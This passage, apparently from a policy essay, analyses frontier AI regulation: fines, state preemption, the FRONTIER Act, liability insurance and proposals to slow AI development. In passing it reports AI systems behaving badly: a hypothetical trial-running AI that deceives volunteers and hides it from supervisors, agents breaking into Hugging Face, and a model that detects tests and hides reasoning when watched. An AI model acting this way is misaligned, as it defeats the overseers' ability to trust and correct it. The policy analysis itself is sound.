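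A power to block models can also serve political ends. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports in *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone's access to them. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no details. Amodei wants safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. However, an administration might avoid that procedure by citing another reason, such as export control.

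### What a breach costs

As with the ban on endless scrolling, a fine deters only if its size times the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model a month early.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3 per cent is $1.2 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

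| Breach | Maximum fine | Chance of getting caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | $1.2 billion | 17% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order, 30 days | $300 million | 67% |

The maximum European fine is 1,200 times the Californian one, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the company expected a fine of $300 million, the chance of getting caught would have to be 67 per cent to deter it. A fine that arrives years later deters less, and the Commission's unfinished cases against TikTok suggest that such delays are likely.

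Supporters of SB 53 can answer that complying with it costs little. If a company saves only $300,000 by not filing a report, a $1 million fine deters it when the chance of getting caught is above 30 per cent. This is a fair defense of the fine for ordinary paperwork, but not for reports that would reveal an accident. Hiding an accident could save a $50 million contract, and outsiders may never learn of it unless an employee tells them.

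Other penalties can deter developers when a fine is too small to do so. A court order to withdraw the model takes away the profit from releasing it early. The FRONTIER Act would also allow up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, and an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. None of these penalties compensates victims, who would have to sue for damages.

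### State laws and the federal floor

States have moved faster than Congress, and the technology industry has repeatedly tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then opposed state laws in other ways, and in February 2026 it wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that HB 286, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

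In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the preemption.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was narrower but set no end date for preemption. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targeted. States could still have regulated the people who use AI, protected children and enforced general laws.

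On November 19 Trahan changed direction and published a summary that turns the clause into a federal floor, so states could keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A 72-hour federal deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state that required reports within 24 hours could keep its rule.

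Some state laws would be harder to compare with the federal one. A state might require reports within 24 hours but for fewer kinds of incident. The bill's drafters would have to say whether to compare such laws as a whole or provision by provision, and whether a court or an agency decides. Comparing them by provision seems better, because a state could then keep its faster deadline without weakening the federal definition of an incident.

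Companies object that a floor leaves them with up to fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the information needed to do it. He said such conflicts are hardest on small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumed.

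These complaints are reasonable about state AI law in general, but weaker against the few laws on frontier developers, which cover only a handful of very large companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes just three such laws. States can also try different rules and let Congress copy what works. Fiefia said on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a state that could not act for that long would have no way to correct a federal mistake.

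### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If President Trump vetoed a bill that every Democrat supported, an override would also need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

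The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early December, and it will expire with the current Congress in January unless its sponsors introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models. Several rival bills go further:

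- Senator Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House, would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.
- Representative Ted Lieu would require a working "kill switch" and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a power to block unsafe models before the election, according to a Reuters report that Freedom Bunker quotes.

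The Associated Press reports that lawmakers have not agreed on preemption or on whether the Senate should create a new committee for AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

Some of a bill's requirements might not apply until more than a year after it passed. Suppose Congress enacted the July version of the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027. The Commerce Department would have until late December to write the main rules. Developers' frameworks and first audits would be due in July 2028. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable license. If the department granted that license in March 2028, verification might not begin until March 2029, and models could change a great deal before then.

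Drafters can shorten the wait by putting the most urgent powers in the statute itself. The bill's emergency orders do not depend on new rules, so the Secretary could issue them from the first day. Congress could also let companies rely on their existing audits until the department has licensed enough IVOs. It could provide for an automatic response when officials miss a deadline, such as an interim standard taking effect. Legislators cannot speed up everything, because setting a deadline will not produce good tests if the department lacks them.

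### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, accuses Anthropic of seeking this. In August he called the FAA-style plan a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He predicted that models would queue for testing, China would win and the system would become "pure regulatory capture", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

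Large companies can gain from regulation because many of its costs are fixed. Townhall's opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that large companies can afford audits that startups cannot. An assessment costing $20 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $40 billion, but 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. The article cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carriers.

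This is a good reason to be careful, but it does not apply well to the FRONTIER Act. Under that bill, a startup would need no auditor until it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Even if audits then cost $20 million a year, three years of them would equal 6 per cent of that spending. A developer could also release a model without approval, so there would be no queue. Amuse on X, which is critical of the bill, accepts that a "garage lab" would not have to go before a licensing board. Its greater concern is that the IVOs could become too few and too close to the companies they check.

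Amodei's plan is more exposed to the charge because it would require models to pass tests, and whoever designs those tests could favor the methods Anthropic already uses. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks says that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A power to block models would also fall hardest on companies that publish their weights, such as Meta, because they cannot fix a dangerous model after releasing it. Sacks tells Anthropic and OpenAI to simply slow down if their models frighten them, because the two companies set the pace.

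Anthropic may well gain from the rules it supports, but this doesn't show that the rules are bad. A careful airline gains when inspectors ground its careless rivals, and so do passengers. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals could keep going and catch up. Sacks's objections are more useful as a guide to drafting a law. It could bar evaluators with financial ties to any developer, require published reasons for every refusal, and set a deadline after which a developer may release a model unless an official objects. It could also limit the tests to a few named dangers, which would help address Sacks's fear that regulators would use approval to censor opinions they dislike.

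### Resilience or the power to block

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to restrictive laws even when nobody has captured them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt inventions slowly. They think the best defenses are often outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so an email filter is more likely than the model to catch the theft.

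Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose "nonproliferation", attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licenses or limits on open models. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect all of society at once. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would fund defenses, collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers and require transparency. Much of SB 53 fits this program, so the disagreement is over the power to block.

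Those who want that power reply that some defenses take longer to build than attacks. If a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, a country might need years to improve its vaccines and detection systems, and it would not have that time if the model's weights were already published. Amodei argues that the dangers are no longer speculative, because Claude Mythos Preview has shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against an agent that breaks into other computers during a test, before any customer has used it.

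A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those agents exploited ordinary security weaknesses, and that fixing these weaknesses would stop human attackers too. Blocking one model also achieves little if a foreign developer releases a similar one six months later.

Whether a block is worthwhile depends on how long it would last and what people do in the meantime. Six months is enough to repair much vulnerable software, but not to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. If the government uses the time for neither, the public loses the benefits of the model and is no safer when the next one arrives. Congress could require the Secretary of Commerce to report, at each 90-day renewal of an emergency order, which defenses the delay has made possible and how much longer the rest will take.

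## Liability and insurance: making developers pay for harm

Liability gives developers a reason to look for dangers themselves, because they have to pay for the harm their models cause. They also usually know more about their models than a regulator does. Liability does not require officials to predict anything, whereas a power to block models works only if somebody recognizes the danger in time.

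Suppose a new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $20 million. The developer can buy three safety measures for $3 million each. The first lowers the chance to 1 per cent, which saves $10 million in expected damage. The second lowers it to 0.5 per cent and saves another $5 million, and the third lowers it to 0.4 per cent and saves only $1 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage will buy the first two and skip the third, which is what a perfectly informed regulator would order.

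Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers lawsuits to a tax on risk. He argues that it is hard to measure how much risk an AI developer's decision adds, but that people can often trace an accident to a particular system afterwards. Carbon dioxide is better suited to a tax because each ton does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

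### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, whereas negligence makes it pay only if it didn't. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and he wants the law to treat frontier AI similarly.

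In theory, a court in a negligence case asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, so it would hold a developer liable for skipping the second safety measure. But Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in practice courts mostly compare a defendant with the best practices in its industry. If no developer had adopted the second measure, a developer sued for skipping it would probably win. That developer would save $3 million and leave the public with an extra $5 million in expected losses.

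Strict liability does not depend on what rivals do. It also makes the developer pay for the risk that remains after every worthwhile precaution, which is $5 million in the example. A developer that expects to earn only $4 million from the model will not release it. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so Weil wants the law to reward developers who invent new precautions as well as those who follow established ones.

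The main objection is that a model may be worth far more to the public than the $4 million its developer earns. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that governments should subsidize useful kinds of AI directly instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. That is right in principle, but officials would often struggle to target subsidies at such widely spread benefits, so strict liability would probably prevent some useful releases.

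### Harm too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $100 billion. If the developer has $50 billion in assets, it can expect to pay at most 1 per cent of that, or $0.5 billion, so its incentive to be careful is 200 times too weak. A safety measure that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would cut society's expected loss by $50 billion but the developer's by only $0.25 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

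Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion in commercial insurance. In 2025 he thought Google or Microsoft could pay a judgment of that size but many AI startups could not. Some of those startups have since become very large, but the harm in the example is 500 times that $20 billion. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might be no working court to hear the claims.

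### Compulsory insurance

Insurers charge developers every year for the risk of an accident, so developers pay part of the cost before anything goes wrong. If insurers charge less for safer practices, developers have a reason to adopt them. The law has to require the insurance, because a company that can escape a debt through bankruptcy has little reason to insure against it.

There is good evidence for this from the Texas oil industry. In a 2019 study that Trout cites, Judson Boomhower found that when the state required producers to post a bond or something similar against environmental damage, about 6 per cent left the market immediately. Those that left were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution then fell sharply.

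Insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else pays for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers limit it with deductibles, inspections and policy conditions. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If every AI company had to carry $100 million in cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

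He would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion in cover for named catastrophes from an independent insurer. After talking to insurers, he expects them to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the cover each year for policies of a few hundred million dollars. He expects them mostly to refuse anything much above $500 million, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to share the risk.

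Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI developer from a reckless one, because insurers have struggled to make that distinction in cybersecurity. Trout answers that even a crude premium, based on the size of a company's operations, would discourage the company from deploying AI too widely. He also notes that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on cyber policies that year came to only 32 per cent of premiums. This suggests that insurers can survive a large loss, but it doesn't show that they make their customers safer.

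Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself would have to keep the model off the market. Insurers would then have much the same power as a licensing agency. Weil accepts this, while Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". An insurer might refuse cover because a model is dangerous or because it has no data.

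Insurance would also leave most of the original gap. In the example, the largest policy on the market would add only $0.2 billion to the $0.5 billion the developer already expects to pay, and the total would still be far below $100 billion.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing $100,000 in harm to each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that sum among the 100 victims, adding $20 million in punitive damages for each.

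The court makes this award while the company can still pay it, and other developers have a reason to reduce similar risks beforehand. But $2 billion is enough only if every deployment this dangerous leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, developers can expect to pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. That might bankrupt the company and leave part of the award unpaid, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

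American law also restricts punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be constitutional. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He notes that some precedents support high multiples and that legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they could not override a constitutional limit.

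The jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. The punitive award would be $200 million if it chose 0.02 per cent and $20 billion if it chose 2 per cent. Weil replies that every safety policy relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. But jurors who have just heard about one failure may overestimate how likely a worse one was.

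The proposal also depends on warning shots, small accidents that reveal a large danger. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give none. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the large risk. He therefore wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely the small accidents are linked to the large risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that some failures of control give a warning.

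### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Its answer, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, caps what the industry has to pay but makes sure that the money exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners take on all liability to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses. The money for victims comes in layers:

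- Each site carries $500 million in private insurance.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This adds about $15 billion.
- A 5 per cent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.
- Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

Because owners may have to pay for one another's accidents, they have a reason to watch one another. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout describes how the industry's own safety body once got a utility's chief executive fired by telling the company's board and the federal regulator that the company had ignored its warnings.

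The largest payout so far followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The system has never faced a large disaster. The 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Nuclear plants also operate under strict regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the insurance has contributed to their safety record.

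Trout would copy much of the nuclear model for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make them build less without making them more careful. Weil rejects the nuclear model because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He wants developers and their insurers to bear the whole risk. The dispute over a $200 billion cap matters mainly for the few companies rich enough to pay more than that, since a developer with $50 billion in assets would go bankrupt before reaching the cap.

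*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. A release of radiation is also easier to recognize than a failure of AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

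Governments can also compensate victims from a public fund. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout thinks such funds do not improve safety, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate, and that they make sense only alongside strict regulation. A government could instead charge each developer according to its risk. But in the $10 trillion example the correct charge would be about $100 billion, twice what the developer owns, so charging it would amount to a ban.

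### Harms that never reach a court

To win damages, people normally have to show that a particular defendant caused them an injury the law recognizes. Suppose 20 online services together crowd out news about a town's budget, and the resulting waste costs each of the town's 100,000 residents $10 a year. Each service's share is 50 cents per resident. Nobody will sue over 50 cents, and a lawyer who combined all the claims would still have to prove how much each service contributed. The law also doesn't generally treat being badly informed as an injury.

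Trout gives the real example of the slow decline of American newsrooms, which involves changing business models, online advertising and social media algorithms all at once. Handover is at least as hard to litigate, since a bank that automates its loans to keep up with its rivals breaks no duty. Races between developers are also hard to litigate. In an example from Weil, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable.

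Courts sometimes relax the rules. In 1980 California's highest court let a woman seek damages from several makers of the drug DES in proportion to their market shares, because she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. But her injury, a tumor, was much clearer than anything the town's residents suffered. American courts have also begun to allow claims over addictive designs that harm children. Federal law shields platforms from claims over what their users post, but Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) explain in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that these cases treat the design itself as a defective product. Liability can therefore reach some narrow objectives if the harm falls heavily on particular people.

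### The law and the insurance market in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. A separate directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased system will have to rely on other laws.

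American courts are applying existing law case by case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family but gives later courts no ruling to follow.

By early December, Congress had passed none of several proposals on AI liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, and would cover financial loss and psychological anguish as well as physical injury (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). In October, Representative Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu,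 *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Another Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Insurers are writing more exclusions for AI. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen by 2025, such as those caused by a chatbot's false statements. But the policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, then prepared new exclusions for generative AI. An uninsured company has more to lose from an accident, so it may be more careful, but if it is small, its victims may get very little compensation.

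### Should obeying safety law protect a company from lawsuits?

In an ordinary American negligence case, obeying a safety law is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. Some proposals would give companies more protection. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defense against some injury claims if a private body had certified their models.

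Supporters of such a shield argue that companies can't plan if they can follow every rule and still lose an enormous lawsuit. A shield could also persuade developers to accept audits they would otherwise avoid. Amodei opposes a shield. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he writes in his November essay, in a passage Zvi quotes and endorses. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is a negligence standard rather than the strict liability Weil supports. He also denies that liability alone can make AI safe.

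A liability shield could remove the incentive in the first example. If the law required only the first safety measure, a protected developer could skip the second, saving $3 million at an expected cost to the public of $5 million. This could happen often in AI, because developers may discover useful precautions long before regulators require them.

A liability shield is easier to justify when officials have examined the product itself. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had individually reviewed and approved. SB 53 has developers write their own frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act uses verifiers paid by companies. Neither amounts to a comparable review, so neither is a good basis for immunity.

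Drafters could instead let compliance protect a company from punitive damages but not from compensating its victims. The company would lose that protection if it had hidden a danger. But if a company had obeyed an inadequate rule, this approach would block Weil's remedy for near misses.

Preemption could also protect companies from lawsuits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would not have preempted general consumer protection and civil rights laws. But the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development, and a developer sued for careless training might argue that the lawsuit was an attempt to do so. Congress could prevent this by expressly preserving claims for damages.

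## Setting a speed limit on AI development

A lawsuit over a dangerous model may take years, and the developer could replace the model several times before a court rules. Legislators and auditors also struggle to keep up. Some researchers and executives therefore want to limit how fast AI develops, as well as require safeguards. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. They write for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

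Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing, which limits how quickly AI advances, from safety regulation. Someone can want strict rules for dangerous models without minding how quickly the next ones arrive, or oppose most safety rules but want slower progress so that companies and governments have time to adapt. Leicht thinks even AI enthusiasts might support pacing, because a government that feels overwhelmed could take control of the technology from the industry.

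### Why speed is a problem in itself

Most of the safeguards in the FRONTIER Act depend on people keeping up with the models. Suppose evaluators need three months to test a model properly, and a developer produces a new one every six months. The evaluators finish each test three months before the next model arrives. If AI speeds up research until a new model arrives every six weeks, the developer will have trained two more by the time the evaluators finish testing one.

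Leicht gives two cases that are more likely. Someone may publish a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos for anyone to use before companies have fixed the software weaknesses that Mythos can exploit. Congress may also take longer to pass a bill than developers take to produce a new generation of models. Amodei likewise describes governments as slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

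Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with safety research, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the advances in training that AI could bring as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* warns that some of the most extreme risks may appear only once AI is greatly speeding up AI research. The time for precautions could therefore shrink just as people need more of it.

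In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI research is moving toward full automation, but they are less sure how much this would speed up progress or whether it would create severe risks. They want the government to prepare to limit the pace of AI development, even though they aren't certain that the benefits of a limit would outweigh its drawbacks.

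### Caps on computing power for research

AI companies use some of their chips to serve customers and others to develop better models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power used to make models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Computing power would be measured in chip-hours, adjusted for chip quality. In the paper's example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

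The easiest way to cheat would be to call capability research something else. Larsen and Dean therefore count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. They also count computing power used to serve customers if the company later trains on the results. But they admit that capability research is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

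Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid arguing over what counts as safety research. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research. It could still label capability research as safety research, but its rivals could then read and copy the results.

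A company could also obey a cap and still speed up. Suppose it cuts capability research from 60 to 15 per cent of its computing power, but its total computing power doubles every year. After two years, it would have as much for capability research as before the cut. It may also learn to do more with each chip. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the cap to prevent research from speeding up.

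Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. Customers would have more computing power but would wait longer for better models. Larsen and Dean doubt that a year is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

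### Waiting periods

Amodei wants the law to require a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. The wait would at first last 60 to 90 days for any significantly more capable model, and a government agency could extend it substantially. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a wait of about nine months. The wait gives people time to examine a model before it shapes the next one. It also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or give its successor its own goals.

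An inspector would need to know when a model's training ended and which later jobs used it, so the logs that Larsen and Dean propose would also help here. A developer could technically comply with the rule by making many small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also describe capability research as safety work, a problem that is already hard to rule out under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day period.

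The public loses little at first, because the developer can sell the model while its own researchers wait to use it. But the law would also have to apply to customers, or a rival could buy access and use the model for its own research on the first day.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports how much delay the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts.

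| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
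| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

These figures are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every model improvement, however small, which he calls generous. Congress could hardly act that quickly, and Amodei's rule would cover only significant improvements, so the real delay would probably be shorter. The 14-day figures assume that developers keep up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

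White-collar automation is probably delayed further because the wait repeats with each new model. If five models in a row each depended entirely on the one before, a 75-day wait for each would add about a year in total. The estimated delays are much shorter, presumably because people and older models keep working during each wait.

The six-week postponement, which resembles Anthropic's, has so little effect because the company's other research continues. Suppose a training run would have taken 16 weeks, but during the postponement researchers find ways to train an equally good model with a quarter less computing power. The run now takes 12 weeks, so the company has recovered four of the six weeks it lost. Meanwhile, the chips reserved for the run are free for experiments, and researchers can keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. Lifland thinks the forecast of two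 or three days is slightly too low but still expects much more from a lasting 14-day rule.

### Thresholds that require a safety case

Caps and waiting periods slow research whether or not it is dangerous. A capability threshold holds back only models that reach a measured level of ability, and only until the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. The developer would show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release.

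Lifland and colleagues describe a version in which outside assessors estimate each company's overall risk and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that ran that risk every month would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, so a limit that sounds strict can still permit a lot of risk. This approach rewards safer methods. Companies might all agree to use an algorithm ten times less efficient if it lowered their assessed risk.

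A developer could still write a persuasive safety case based on tests that prove very little. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra recognized about half the time that researchers were testing it. When the researchers told the model that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

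Nobody can say in advance how long a threshold would delay development. The delay would be a few weeks if developers can easily produce the required evidence, but the threshold would become an indefinite ban if nobody can.

### Delayed release

A rule that developers must delay releasing finished models is the easiest to check, since everyone can see when a company starts selling a model. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count delayed release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing during the delay. A company could also get around the rule by giving favored customers early access and calling it a trial.

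Delaying a model's release gives software companies time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Meanwhile, customers go without a finished product and the developer loses sales. A law would have to restrict internal use to slow development as well, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could do.

### OpenAI's proposal and perplexity

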